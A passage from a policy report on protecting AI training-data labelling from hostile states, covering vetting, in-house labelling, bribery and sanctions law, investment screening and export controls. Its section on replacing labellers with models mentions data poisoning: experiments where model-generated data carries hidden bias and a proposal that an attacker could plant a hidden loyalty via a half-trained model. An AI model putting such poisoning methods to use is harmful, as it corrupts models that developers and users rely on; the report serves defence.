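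Location rules exclude some people whose languages and expertise developers need. In 2025 OpenAI's rule excluded people living in Ukraine and Myanmar, so a vendor would have had to find Ukrainian and Burmese speakers elsewhere. Location rules can also make sabotage easier, because each remaining worker has more influence over what the model learns. If a rule removes 40 of the 50 people who can judge answers in a language, each of the other ten has five times as much influence.

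Duplicate labelling costs far more than vetting. Background checks added about 5% to the price of the example order, whereas having three people label every item triples it. A developer on a limited budget should probably check every worker once, recheck a few at random, and pay for duplicate labels only on subjects a state might care about.

### Bringing the work in-house

A developer that employs its own labellers doesn't have to worry about a vendor's owners, subcontractors or other clients. It can issue the computers, see who comes to work and offer steady jobs. But it would struggle to employ specialists in hundreds of fields and languages, most of whom it needs for only a few weeks. In-house jobs aren't always steady either. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 members of its large in-house labelling team, Business Insider reported.

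Employees can also do more damage than outside labellers because they have access to more of the company, including offices that a labeller in Nairobi could not enter. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, Ma reports. He has pleaded not guilty, according to 凤凰网.

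Hiring specialists directly as contractors cuts out the vendor but keeps some of its weaknesses. Under Anthropic's agreement for individuals, contractors use their own equipment, can't pass the work to anyone else without consent, and must promptly report leaks. Their duty of confidentiality ends five years after the contract starts unless the two sides renew it. The agreement doesn't mention background checks. Direct hiring could suit a dozen chemists writing rubrics, if the developer vets them separately, but not a project that needs hundreds of people.

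### Replacing labellers with models

Developers already use models, which nobody can bribe or threaten, for much of this work. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be less harmful by replacing human labels on harm with another model's judgements, which followed a short list of written principles. Using models this way removes most of the people a state could approach and reduces the number who need to see the method.

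Using a grading model in place of labellers concentrates the risk, because a corrupted model corrupts every comparison it makes, while a dishonest labeller corrupts only hundreds. The model's written instructions become as sensitive as the guidelines that Scale left open to editing, and whoever can change them needs the closest vetting. A state's best target would then be an engineer at the developer instead of a labeller at the vendor.

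Data generated by a model can also carry a bias that readers can't see, as the *Phantom Transfer* experiments showed. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use it to create harmless-looking data that plants a hidden loyalty. It also suggests that developers add data generated during training only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Labellers who paste in a chatbot's answers already create a version of this problem, because the developer doesn't know which model wrote the answers or who trained it.

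Grading models are also trained partly on human data, so earlier corruption of that data could still affect their grading after the labellers have gone. The safest arrangement is probably to let models do most routine grading, have a small, well-paid group check random samples, and keep human experts on the subjects where a state would most like to change the answer. There would be fewer of these experts than there are labellers today, and a state would gain more from bribing each one.

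## Do anti-bribery laws cover a state that pays a private labeller?

The two American laws on foreign bribery do not cover a state that pays a private labeller. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 punishes people and companies that bribe foreign officials. The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act (FEPA), first passed in December 2023, punishes foreign officials who demand or take bribes. But when a state recruits a labeller, an official pays the bribe and a private worker takes it. Laws against bribery between private parties fit this case much better, but some countries where labellers live don't have one, and an intelligence officer who stays at home can ignore all of them.

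### The wording of the FCPA and FEPA

The FCPA forbids companies with securities registered in the United States from corruptly giving or offering "anything of value" to "any foreign official" to influence what the official does "in his official capacity". Parallel provisions cover "domestic concerns" (American citizens, residents and companies) and foreigners who act on American soil. The bribe must also be meant to help someone obtain or retain business.

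An offer of a bribe is enough for a conviction, according to the 2020 guide to the FCPA from the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The guide describes a New York property broker who paid a middleman $500,000 as an advance on a bribe to a foreign official. The middleman didn't know the official and kept the money, but a court still convicted the broker.

FEPA's current wording comes from the U.S. Congress's *Foreign Extortion Prevention Technical Corrections Act* (2024), which replaced the original version before anyone had used it. A foreign official may not "corruptly demand, seek, receive, accept, or agree to receive or accept" anything of value "personally or for any other person or nongovernmental entity" in return for official favours. The law applies anywhere in the world if the payer is a domestic concern or a company listed in the United States. Otherwise,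 the official, or somebody acting for the official, has to be in U.S. territory. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

### An agent pays a labeller to falsify rankings

Suppose an intelligence officer pays a labeller in Nairobi $5,000 to mark the wrong answers as better on questions about a border dispute. The FCPA doesn't apply, because the labeller is not a foreign official. FEPA doesn't apply either, because it covers foreign officials who demand or take bribes, and the officer is paying one.

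Some labellers have public jobs. A doctor at a state hospital or a lecturer at a public university is probably a foreign official under the FCPA, which covers even junior employees of government-controlled bodies. That still wouldn't help a prosecutor, because the bribe has to influence the doctor's official work, and ranking a chatbot's answers at home in the evening isn't part of that work.

Developers could also use the FCPA's test of government control to screen vendors. A company normally counts as part of a government only if the government owns most of it, but the Department of Justice's guide mentions bribery convictions involving a Malaysian telephone company that was 43% state-owned. The finance ministry had a veto over major spending, and most senior officers were political appointees. A vendor like that would pass OpenAI's ownership rule, but a developer that also asked about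 vetoes and appointments would notice the government's control.

### An official demands access in return for a licence

Suppose an American vendor applies to open an office abroad, and an official promises a licence if the vendor hands over its clients' labelling guidelines. The vendor is a domestic concern and FEPA applies abroad, so whether the official has broken FEPA depends mainly on who will get the guidelines.

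If the official wants to sell the confidential files or pass them to a cousin's company, FEPA probably covers the demand. A court would have to accept that the files are a thing of value, but that seems likely, since prosecutors have treated school fees and jobs for officials' children as bribes under the FCPA.

If the official wants the guidelines for the government itself, FEPA appears not to cover the demand, because a government is not a "nongovernmental entity". A prosecutor could argue that a government is "any other person", but then Congress would have had no reason to write "nongovernmental". American courts also usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include a sovereign state. The FCPA similarly prohibits payments to officials but not to governments. No court appears to have ruled on FEPA's wording.

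This is a serious gap in protection against states compromising vendors. Congress wrote FEPA to deal with corruption, in which officials abuse their positions for private gain. An intelligence officer who extracts a vendor's files for a government is doing what that government employs them to do.

The 2024 changes also made it easier to use intermediaries abroad. FEPA's original definition of a foreign official included people who acted for a government unofficially, whom Transnational Litigation Blog's *The U.S. Takes the Fight Against Bribery to Foreign Officials* (2024) calls "gray cardinals". Congress removed them, so a businessman close to a president can now pass on a bribe demand in the president's own capital without being liable as an official. Subcontractors have less protection too. If an official in Nairobi demands a bribe from a Kenyan company that labels data for an American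 vendor, FEPA applies only if the Kenyan company counts as the vendor's agent.

The vendor may be tempted to pay the official to drop the demand. That would break the FCPA, and commercial pressure, such as a threat to the vendor's licence, is no defence. Congress reasoned that a company which has to pay to enter a market can decide not to enter it. Payments made under an imminent threat of physical harm do not break the FCPA, and the guide gives the example of paying to stop someone dynamiting an oil rig. A vendor can therefore pay to protect its local manager from imminent violence.

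### A vendor bribes an official and becomes open to blackmail

The FCPA applies when an American company bribes a foreign official. For example, American authorities alleged that managers at Cognizant, an American outsourcing company, had authorised a bribe of about $2 million to an Indian official for a building permit. If a labelling vendor did the same, the official's government would hold proof of a crime that could send the vendor's managers to prison. The government could offer to keep quiet if the vendor gave someone it had chosen a job on a particular project.

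Strict enforcement gives the blackmailer more power over a vendor that has already paid a bribe, because the vendor has more reason to fear prosecution, but it also discourages vendors from paying bribes. A vendor can escape the blackmail by confessing. Cognizant reported itself and paid about $25 million to settle, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. Even companies that report themselves usually face some kind of settlement, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). A developer could make confession easier by promising in its contract not to drop a vendor automatically for reporting a bribe.

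Small payments can create the same problem. The FCPA has an exception for payments that speed up routine tasks, such as processing a visa or connecting a telephone. These payments may still break local law, so the local police could use them to pressure a vendor even if it complies with the FCPA.

FEPA would let American prosecutors charge the official who took the original bribe. But if the official's government later demands access in return for silence, that demand falls into the same gap as the licence.

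### The first FEPA case

The Justice Department announced its first FEPA prosecution on 16 November 2026, nearly three years after Congress passed the original law. Prosecutors allege that Ada Serrano, Honduras's consul general in Atlanta from July 2022 to March 2026, sold appointments at the consulate. *Former Honduran consulate leader indicted in Atlanta bribery case* (Manins, 2026) reports that a Tennessee company charged its clients about $300 each, which covered transport to the consulate and the bribe. Prosecutors believe Serrano collected at least $375,000 in cash. Since each bribe was less than $300, that would have required more than 1,250 clients.

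Prosecutors also charged Serrano's two sons and a former consulate employee with conspiracy. The prosecutors say their evidence includes financial records, text messages, cooperating witnesses and covert recordings of the defendants discussing how to avoid detection. Serrano faces up to 40 years in prison on three counts. She has pleaded not guilty, according to *Excónsul de Honduras en Atlanta, Ada Serrano, se declara no culpable* (Maldonado, 2026).

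The case will not test how far FEPA reaches abroad because, as WilmerHale points out, Serrano allegedly took the bribes in the United States. The sums are also small by the standards of FCPA cases. Prosecutors allege that the sons deposited the cash in their own accounts, $100 to $6,000 at a time. A vendor that receives a demand for a few thousand dollars therefore shouldn't assume that American prosecutors will ignore it.

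Nobody has publicly charged the Tennessee company. WilmerHale suggests that charges may come later, that the company may have cooperated, or that the payments may fall within the FCPA's exception for routine tasks, which FEPA doesn't have. The lack of charges gives vendors some encouragement to report demands, but they can't rely much on one unexplained decision.

This was close to the easiest kind of case to prosecute. The official lived in Atlanta and allegedly kept the money, and the investigators had recordings. An intelligence officer who demands data from a vendor would probably be abroad and acting for their government. One posted to the United States as a diplomat would normally have immunity from prosecution.

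### Britain's Bribery Act

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 covers private workers directly. Section 1 makes it a crime to offer or give someone an advantage to get them to do their work improperly, and section 2 makes it a crime to accept one. "Improperly" means breaching an expectation of good faith, impartiality or trust, judged by what a reasonable person in Britain would expect. Vendors expect labellers to rank answers in good faith, so offering or accepting the $5,000 bribe would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years.

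Britain can prosecute bribery only if part of the offence takes place in Britain or the offender has a close connection with the country, as British citizens and residents do. If a foreign officer bribes a Kenyan labeller in Nairobi, Britain probably can't prosecute either of them, even if the corrupted labels go to Google DeepMind in London.

Section 13 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 provides a defence for bribery that is necessary for the work of Britain's intelligence services. Other governments presumably also tolerate bribery by their own intelligence officers and won't extradite them for it.

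Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act has probably had the most effect on companies. It makes a company liable if someone working for it pays a bribe to win it business or another commercial advantage, and the only defence is that the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. But when a state bribes a labeller, the vendor's worker takes the bribe and the vendor is the victim, so a vendor with weak controls commits no offence under section 7. Compliance departments have spent 15 years looking for improper payments by the company, and a state's payment to a labeller never passes through the company's accounts.

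### American law on private bribery

The United States has no general federal law against private bribery, but most states have their own. In California, where Mercor and Scale AI have their headquarters, employees commit an offence if they secretly and corruptly accept more than $250 to use their position for someone else's benefit. The payer also commits an offence. The law also covers agents, but a labeller who works as an independent contractor could argue that they are neither an employee nor an agent.

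The Travel Act of 1961 lets federal prosecutors enforce US states' bribery laws by making it a federal crime to travel between states or countries, or to use the mail, telephone or internet, to commit certain state offences. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that these offences include bribing private employees. The maximum sentence is usually five years.

The closest precedent for bribing labellers is a Travel Act case about Amazon. According to the Department of Justice's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), consultants to merchants on Amazon's marketplace paid more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. One defendant, Nishad Kunju, allegedly took bribes as a support worker in Hyderabad, then left Amazon and bribed his former colleagues. Prosecutors estimated that the scheme was worth more than $100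 million to the merchants, about a thousand times the bribes.

The Coinbase case showed only that outsourced workers would sell information. At Amazon, the bribed workers also falsified decisions. They approved baseless appeals that they had helped to write, put products back on sale that Amazon had removed over safety complaints, and suspended the accounts of their clients' competitors. They took money to misjudge cases they were supposed to decide under Amazon's written policies, which is very close to what a bribed labeller would do. In return for the same bribes, they also leaked Amazon's confidential procedures and algorithms.

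The punishments were fairly light. The IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) reports that three of the five defendants in the United States went to prison for 10 to 20 months, and that the other two received probation with home confinement. Kunju, the only one of the six whom prosecutors described as having taken bribes, was still a fugitive in September 2023. The United States therefore punished the people who paid from inside the country, but a state would use a payer abroad.

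### Honest-services fraud and the football cases

Prosecutors can also treat private bribery as fraud. Under US federal law, using bribes or kickbacks to deprive an employer of an employee's honest work is honest-services fraud. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years, and the law can apply to bribery abroad. In July 2025, a federal appeals court in New York restored the convictions of a television executive, Hernan Lopez, and a marketing company, Full Play, for bribing South American football officials. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Reinstates FIFA Bribery Convictions* (2025) explains that the court considered the victim's location irrelevant because the bribes had passed through American banks. On that reasoning, a foreign agent who paid a Kenyan labeller through an American bank could face charges in New York.

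The Supreme Court set that ruling aside on 12 January 2026, after the government told the Court in December 2025 that it wanted to drop the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *FIFA Bribery, Money Laundering Ruling Vacated by Supreme Court* (2026). A judge in Brooklyn dismissed the charges in May.

Bloomberg Government reported two reasons why the government dropped the case. The US Attorney in Brooklyn said it did not fit the administration's priorities, which include homeland security, drug trafficking and violent crime, according to *World Cup Bribery Convictions at Risk as US Wins Dismissals* (2026). *US Attorney Dropped FIFA Bribery Case at Trump Official’s Behest* reports that the Justice Department's leaders also feared the Supreme Court would take the case and rule against them. If priorities were the real reason, a hostile state's bribery at an AI vendor might still interest prosecutors,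 since it is a security matter. If the real reason was fear of losing, prosecutors may be reluctant to rely on honest-services fraud in any case about private bribery abroad.

*Brief for the United States* (Sauer and Laing, 2025) sets out a question that would matter in a labelling case: whether a bribe can be honest-services fraud if no other law prohibits it. If it can't, the offence would be hardest to use in countries that don't outlaw private bribery, where prosecutors need it most. It would also matter whether a labeller owes the vendor the kind of loyalty that the offence protects. A contractor who ranks answers for a few weeks may owe nothing beyond the terms of the contract, unlike the football officials, who held positions of trust.

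### The EU's directive

The EU has required its members to outlaw private bribery since 2003, and in April 2026 it adopted a directive with more detailed rules. The directive (Council of the EU, 2026) covers anyone who offers or gives an "undue advantage" to someone working for a private organisation "in any capacity" to get them to breach their duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU Anti-Corruption Directive* (2026), this wording includes people on service or consultancy contracts, so the directive avoids the uncertainty about contractors that exists in California.

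The definition of a breach of duty suits labelling well because it includes breaking professional instructions that apply within the business, and a vendor's guidelines are such instructions. A labeller who deliberately ranks answers against the guidelines in return for money would meet the definition, even if nobody could prove that the labels had damaged a model. The directive also covers offers and promises, so an approach is an offence even if the labeller rejects it.

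The offence has to take place "in the course of economic, financial, or business or commercial activities". An intelligence officer might claim to be doing none of these, but the labeller certainly is. A court would probably accept the labeller's activity as enough, though the wording is unclear.

Under the directive, the maximum fine for companies must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. As under Britain's section 7, a company is liable only if the offence was committed for its benefit, so the rules would punish a vendor that bribed an official but not one whose labeller a state had bribed. The directive's definition of a legal person also excludes states exercising state authority, so no court could use these rules to fine the intelligence service behind the bribe.

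Member states have until June 2028 to change their laws. They must be able to prosecute offences committed on their territory or by their own nationals, and may extend their jurisdiction to other offences. The maximum prison sentence for private bribery must be at least three years, while Britain's maximum is ten.

### Countries where labellers work

The UN Convention against Corruption asks countries only to consider making private bribery a crime, so their laws vary.

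| Country | Is it a bribery offence to pay a private worker to betray an employer? | Other offences a prosecutor might use |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes, under the Bribery Act 2016, with up to ten years in prison for payer and recipient | Computer misuse |
| India | No general offence; the main anti-corruption law concerns public servants | Cheating, criminal breach of trust, copying or altering computer data without permission |
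| Philippines | No general offence; the bribery and anti-graft laws concern public officers | Fraud, revealing an employer's industrial secrets |

Kenya's law resembles Britain's but adds a reporting duty that vendors could use. Anyone in a position of authority at a private company must report suspected bribery to the anti-corruption commission within 24 hours. A project lead in Nairobi who hears that a stranger has offered a labeller money would have to tell the authorities a day before OpenAI's contract required the vendor to tell OpenAI. It is hard to know how often people obey this rule.

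In India and the Philippines, prosecutors would probably find it easier to charge theft than sabotage. A labeller in India who copies a client's guidelines without permission may break the country's computer law, but one who enters a wrong answer on the vendor's form has copied nothing and was allowed to use the form. A prosecutor could charge this as cheating, because the labeller accepted wages for false work, but would have to prove that the answer was dishonest rather than mistaken. The Philippine offence of revealing secrets applies to workers at a "manufacturing or industrial establishment", and a labelling company may not be one.

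These gaps can also make extradition harder. Countries usually hand over a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and private bribery alone may not meet that test in India. But American prosecutors also charged Kunju with wire fraud, which is easier to match to an Indian offence. The IRS doesn't explain why he remained free.

A developer can act on this when it chooses vendors. A recruiter who bribes a labeller risks ten years in prison in Nairobi but may face no bribery charge in Manila, so a vendor in Nairobi offers more protection than one in Manila with identical security and similar workers.

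### How the United States enforces its laws now

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new FCPA cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to review its guidelines. He argued that prosecutors had stretched the law too far and put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. He said this also harmed national security, because it depends partly on American companies winning access to minerals, ports and other assets abroad.

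New guidelines in June directed prosecutors to concentrate on misconduct by individuals and on bribery that involves cartels, takes business from American companies or threatens national security, and to leave routine business practices alone. A vendor that bribed an official and then let a foreign service into an AI developer's project would fit the national security category, provided that prosecutors learned about the foreign service. They might not pursue a bribe for a building permit. In April 2025, during the pause, the department dropped its charges over the Indian permit against two former Cognizant executives.

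Prosecutions have continued on a smaller scale. The Department of Justice (2025) announced in September 2025 that a jury had convicted the head of a Georgia clothing company. He had bribed Honduran officials to win $10 million in uniform contracts (Appel, *Former US clothing business CEO faces 25 years for bribery in Honduras*). In October 2026, two men pleaded guilty to FCPA conspiracies and a judge upheld a former banker's conviction over a power plant in Ghana (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

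Many of these cases are old, however. One of the October pleas came from Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company that had settled its part of the case in 2012. The other concerned a Brazilian contract awarded in 2008. Convictions in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how many investigations began after the pause, and the pause's effect on new investigations may not be visible for several years.

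Critics think the damage is already considerable. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause, staff cuts and reversals on sanctions have weakened American enforcement. *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* (Carothers, 2026) describes a wider retreat, including closed offices, cancelled aid programmes and rules that the government no longer enforces. European governments may do some of this work instead, and *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (Kozlov, 2026) reports signs that they are willing to, even without the United States.

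Defenders can cite the Serrano case as evidence that the department still prosecutes foreign bribery but has changed its targets. The department charged the foreign official who allegedly demanded the money and has not publicly charged the American company that paid. This fits the administration's view that American companies are often the victims of foreign corruption, though one case can't show whether prosecutors will regularly use FEPA this way.

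Bribery remained illegal despite the pause. Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a charge, so a vendor that paid an official in 2026 could still be charged in 2031, under a different president. In the meantime, the official's government could use the threat of prosecution to blackmail the vendor.

The FCPA pause makes almost no difference when a state pays a labeller directly, because the FCPA never applied to such payments. The end of the football case matters more, because it removed a ruling that prosecutors could have used against private bribery abroad. Prosecutors can still use the Travel Act. If they can show that the payer was working for a foreign government, they may prefer espionage or foreign-agent charges, which don't require proof of a bribe.

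## What can sanctions, investment screening and data rules stop?

Anti-bribery laws punish a payment once somebody has proved it corrupt. Sanctions, investment screening and data rules apply earlier and need no proof of a bribe, because they restrict whom a company may pay, who may buy it and who may see its files. Sanctions can penalise a vendor that pays a North Korean by mistake, and investment screening can keep a hostile government from buying a vendor. These rules protect the training data itself much less, because Congress and the agencies wrote them mostly with banks, telephone networks and medical records in mind.

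### How American sanctions work

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned people, companies and government bodies. American citizens, residents and companies must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and may not pay or buy from that party without a licence. Some sanctions programmes restrict nearly all dealings with a country. The North Korea programme freezes the property of the whole government and the ruling party, whether or not OFAC has listed the particular office. It also bans the import of services from North Korea, directly or indirectly.

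OFAC treats a company as listed if listed persons together own 50% or more of it, so two listed persons with 25% each are enough. The rule also applies through chains of companies. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of a labelling vendor, Americans can't deal with the vendor, even though the listed person's economic share is only a quarter. But if the same person owned 49% of the vendor directly and ran it in practice, the rule wouldn't apply, and OFAC would only advise caution.

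Criminal penalties require a wilful breach, but a company can owe a civil penalty for a payment it had no idea was illegal.

### A vendor that pays a North Korean by mistake

Suppose a North Korean in China uses a borrowed American identity to label data for an American vendor, which pays $1,200 a week for 50 weeks. Workers like this usually answer to a ministry, a party body or a front company, so the vendor has probably paid the North Korean government $60,000. The vendor made the payments and is the most likely to face a penalty. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, warns that employers in this position could be breaching UN, American and British sanctions.

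Paying only the vendor may not protect the developer. In 2019 e.l.f. Cosmetics, an American company, paid OFAC $996,080 because two of its Chinese suppliers had put North Korean materials into false eyelash kits. The company had bought 156 shipments worth about $4.4 million. OFAC noted that the company's checks on suppliers had concentrated on quality. Most checks on labelling vendors do the same. The North Korean rules cover services, such as ranking, as well as goods.

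OFAC does not appear to have publicly penalised any company, labelling vendor or otherwise, for unknowingly paying a North Korean IT worker. It can close cases privately with a warning letter, so some such cases may have ended that way. American prosecutors have generally described the employers as victims and charged the people who helped the workers get hired.

A compliance programme reduces a penalty but isn't a defence. In its 2019 guidance, OFAC asks for commitment from managers, a risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training. Many companies also check workers' names against OFAC's list, as Group-IB recommends, but this does little against a borrowed identity, because the name belongs to an innocent American. Group-IB found a folder for one fake developer that listed accounts with Payoneer, Wise and PayPal, as well as a bank account. It advises employers to pay salaries only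 into accounts at licensed banks, and only if the name on the account matches the worker's. That would make the scheme harder to run, but it would also shut out honest labellers in countries where people are more likely to have a mobile wallet than a bank account.

### Does the threat of a penalty discourage reporting?

OFAC publishes a formula for the starting point of a civil penalty, which it then adjusts for things like cooperation and a clean record. The formula depends on whether the company reported itself first and whether the case is "egregious", which mostly means reckless or deliberate. Each payment can count as a separate breach. With the 2025 maximum of $377,700 per breach, the 50 payments in the example give these figures:

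| | Vendor reports itself | OFAC finds out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Egregious case | About $9.4 million | About $18.9 million |

On these figures alone, a vendor should nearly always report. In an ordinary case, staying silent would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below 6%.

Suppose the vendor would also lose a $2 million contract if the developer heard about the worker. Reporting would then cost $2.03 million for certain, while silence would cost $2.5 million if OFAC found out and nothing if it didn't. A vendor that cared only about money would stay silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 81%, or above about 10% if it expected OFAC to treat the silence as egregious. The fear of losing a customer therefore probably discourages reporting more than the fear of OFAC does.

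A vendor that discovers the worker before the last payday has to freeze the unpaid wages and report them to OFAC within ten business days. A vendor that has already paid all the wages generally has no duty to report the payments to OFAC, though its contract may require it to tell the developer.

Liability could also discourage vendors from looking for wrongdoing. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that companies held strictly liable for their workers' crimes may avoid monitoring them, because monitoring produces evidence against the company. OFAC's penalty discounts for compliance programmes and self-reporting are meant to counter this.

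Some evidence suggests that sanctions push companies to screen harder. OpenAI, for example, bans labellers who live in countries under comprehensive American sanctions. Evidence that sanctions discourage reporting is mostly indirect. Security officials told Axios that nearly every large company has hired a North Korean by accident, yet few companies have said so publicly. Embarrassment would explain their silence as well as fear of penalties would. KnowBe4, a security training company, announced in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean, and no penalty is publicly known to have followed. If other companies noticed, this should have made reporting look safer.

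### Britain and the European Union

Since June 2022, Britain has also imposed civil penalties without proof that the offender knew it was breaching sanctions. Its ownership test is broader than the American one because it covers companies that a listed person controls, as well as those in which the person owns more than half. A vendor that a listed person controlled with a 49% stake would therefore fall under British sanctions but might escape American ones. The British rules matter to Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London.

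Control also matters under EU rules, but a company isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. A European developer would probably not be liable if a North Korean who had hidden their identity well worked on its project. It would need to show that it had made reasonable checks, so it has some reason to make them, and less to fear from reporting what it finds.

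### Whom sanctions miss

Sanctions restrict whom a vendor can pay, regardless of what the worker does. A vendor breaches them by paying a North Korean, even one who ranks every answer honestly. But it can pay ordinary wages to a Kenyan who corrupts a thousand comparisons for Chinese intelligence without a breach, because no sanctions programme covers that worker. China isn't under a whole-country programme either.

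A bribe might break sanctions if it came from a listed agency, such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and passed through an American bank. But only the payer and perhaps the labeller would face penalties, and only after investigators had traced the money. If an agency instead threatens a labeller's parents, investigators have no payment to trace.

OFAC also has to find an intermediary before it can list one. In July 2025 it listed Gayk Asatryan, a Russian businessman. It said he had signed a ten-year contract in 2024 to bring up to 30 North Korean IT workers to his companies in Russia. A vendor that checked his name and those of his companies against the list before then would have found nothing. A listing still has some value, because banks around the world tend to drop anyone on the list. That would hurt a company that brokers labelling accounts in dollars, but not an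 individual who rents out one account and can stop at any time.

### Foreign investment in vendors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign purchase that gives the buyer control of any American business, including a labelling vendor, and the president can block the purchase. For example, CFIUS could investigate a Chinese company's attempt to buy Surge AI even if nobody notified it of the deal.

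CFIUS's power over smaller stakes is narrower. It applies only if the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gets something beyond a financial return, such as a board seat or access to confidential technical information. "Critical technology" mainly means things already under export control, which ordinary labelling guidelines and preference data are not. A state-backed fund could therefore buy 10% of a small vendor, take a board seat and learn which developers are ordering chemistry tasks, and CFIUS might have no power over the deal.

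Some vendors probably fall into the personal-data category because of their files on workers. The category covers face and voice templates if a business holds them on more than a million people. It exempts data on a company's own employees, but most labellers are contractors. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, though it is unclear how many have provided such data. So CFIUS may be able to examine a minority stake in a large vendor because the vendor holds workers' passports and interviews, but not because the vendor knows several developers' training methods.

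CFIUS cannot review a foreign investor's purchase of a Kenyan or Indian subcontractor that has no American business. It also cannot review purchases by American investors, so it had no role in Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

### Foreign companies that supply American developers

The Commerce Department has a separate power over information and communications technology and services (ICTS). It can ban or set conditions on Americans' purchases of ICTS from anyone owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". These adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

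This is the American power best suited to dealing with a vendor that a hostile state controls. It has no 50% threshold, and Commerce can act on a risk of sabotage without proving that any has happened. Its regulations let it review technology integral to artificial intelligence, which almost certainly includes labelling software. Paying people to rank answers is less certain to qualify, because the regulations cover services "primarily intended" for processing, storing or communicating data electronically, and a vendor could argue that it sells human judgement. Commerce does not appear to have tested whether the regulations cover such work.

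The regulations also treat citizens of an adversary country as subject to its jurisdiction wherever they live, unless they are American citizens or permanent residents. Commerce could therefore restrict an American vendor's use of labellers in China, or of Chinese citizens in Nairobi, but it would first have to open a review or write a rule, and it is unlikely to do that for one worker. The regulations would still not cover a bribed labeller from a friendly country.

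### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to six "countries of concern", including China, Russia and North Korea, and to people and companies tied to them. It covers six kinds of data, each above a threshold. The threshold is more than 1,000 Americans for biometric data, such as images and voice prints used to identify people, and more than 10,000 for health records. The rule bans selling such data to those countries but allows employees and suppliers there to handle most kinds, only under strict security requirements. OpenAI's special ownership terms for vendors with bulk sensitive data about Americans closely match the rule.

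The rule covers labelling only where the work involves enough of this personal data. An American hospital that sent 20,000 patients' notes to labellers in Shanghai would have to follow it, but a developer that sent them 20,000 invented medical questions wouldn't, even if the accompanying rubrics revealed exactly how it planned to improve its model. The rule also protects only Americans, so it probably wouldn't cover Katya's second project at Mercor, which used conversations that seemed to come from Malaysian and Vietnamese users.

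Under data rules, a vendor that keeps face images of more than 1,000 American labellers to verify their identities can't freely let staff in China open them. This restriction would help protect the labellers from foreign recruiters, unless the recruiters buy stolen copies.

Unlike sanctions, this rule applies only if the company knew, or reasonably should have known, about the foreign connection. A vendor fooled by a convincing false identity therefore has a better defence under this rule than under OFAC sanctions.

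### Testing the rules on Mercor's plans in Asia

Osawa reports, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants more Chinese developers as customers. The plan shows how little current law restricts a vendor that works for both American developers and their Chinese competitors.

US export controls also bar anyone without a licence from sending American goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For many of these organisations, the licence requirement covers even ordinary software.

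| Rule | Effect on a sale to a Chinese developer |
|---|---|
| OFAC sanctions | None, unless the customer is listed or listed persons own half of it |
| CFIUS | None, unless the customer also invests in the vendor |
| Commerce's ICTS power | None, because it covers what Americans buy |
| Bulk-data rule | Bans the sale of sensitive data on enough Americans, but not other training data |
| Export controls | Require a licence if the customer is on the Entity List or the product contains controlled technology |

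Most of Mercor's plan therefore looks legal. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk saw data indicating Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Alibaba does not appear to be on the Entity List, and practice tasks in ordinary programming are unlikely to contain controlled technology. ChinaTalk warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military uses, but did not establish that any vendor had sold them to China.

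Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, published by the legal site Lawfare, that "there is no rule at all" at present. This is nearly true, but the Entity List is an exception. EconoTimes reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes Surge AI sold environments to Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai and is on the list. An environment is software, so sending an American-made one to Zhipu would probably require a licence. Surge may not have broken the law, because the sale may not have happened, Surge may have had a licence, or the software may have come from somewhere the rules don't cover. It is also unclear whether the rules treat a file of human rankings, which isn't a program, as technology.

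Where Mercor has offices could matter more than who its customers are. Hovde notes that government rules can require Chinese developers to use data processed in mainland China, which gives vendors a reason to open offices there as well as in places like Singapore. Staff in mainland China would be legally required to help its intelligence agencies. The bulk-data rule would restrict their access to Americans' passports and face images, but no American rule would generally stop them from opening OpenAI's or Anthropic's labelling guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to forbid that in their contracts.

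### What Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed

In a September 2025 white paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hovde recommends using existing powers more widely by requiring foreign investors to notify CFIUS before investing in an American labelling company. At present, notice is compulsory mainly for investments involving export-controlled technology and for investors in which a foreign government has a large share. Requiring it for every labelling company would need a rule change, but Hovde thinks the government could probably use guidance to require it now for vendors whose data trains models in areas relevant to national security or critical infrastructure.

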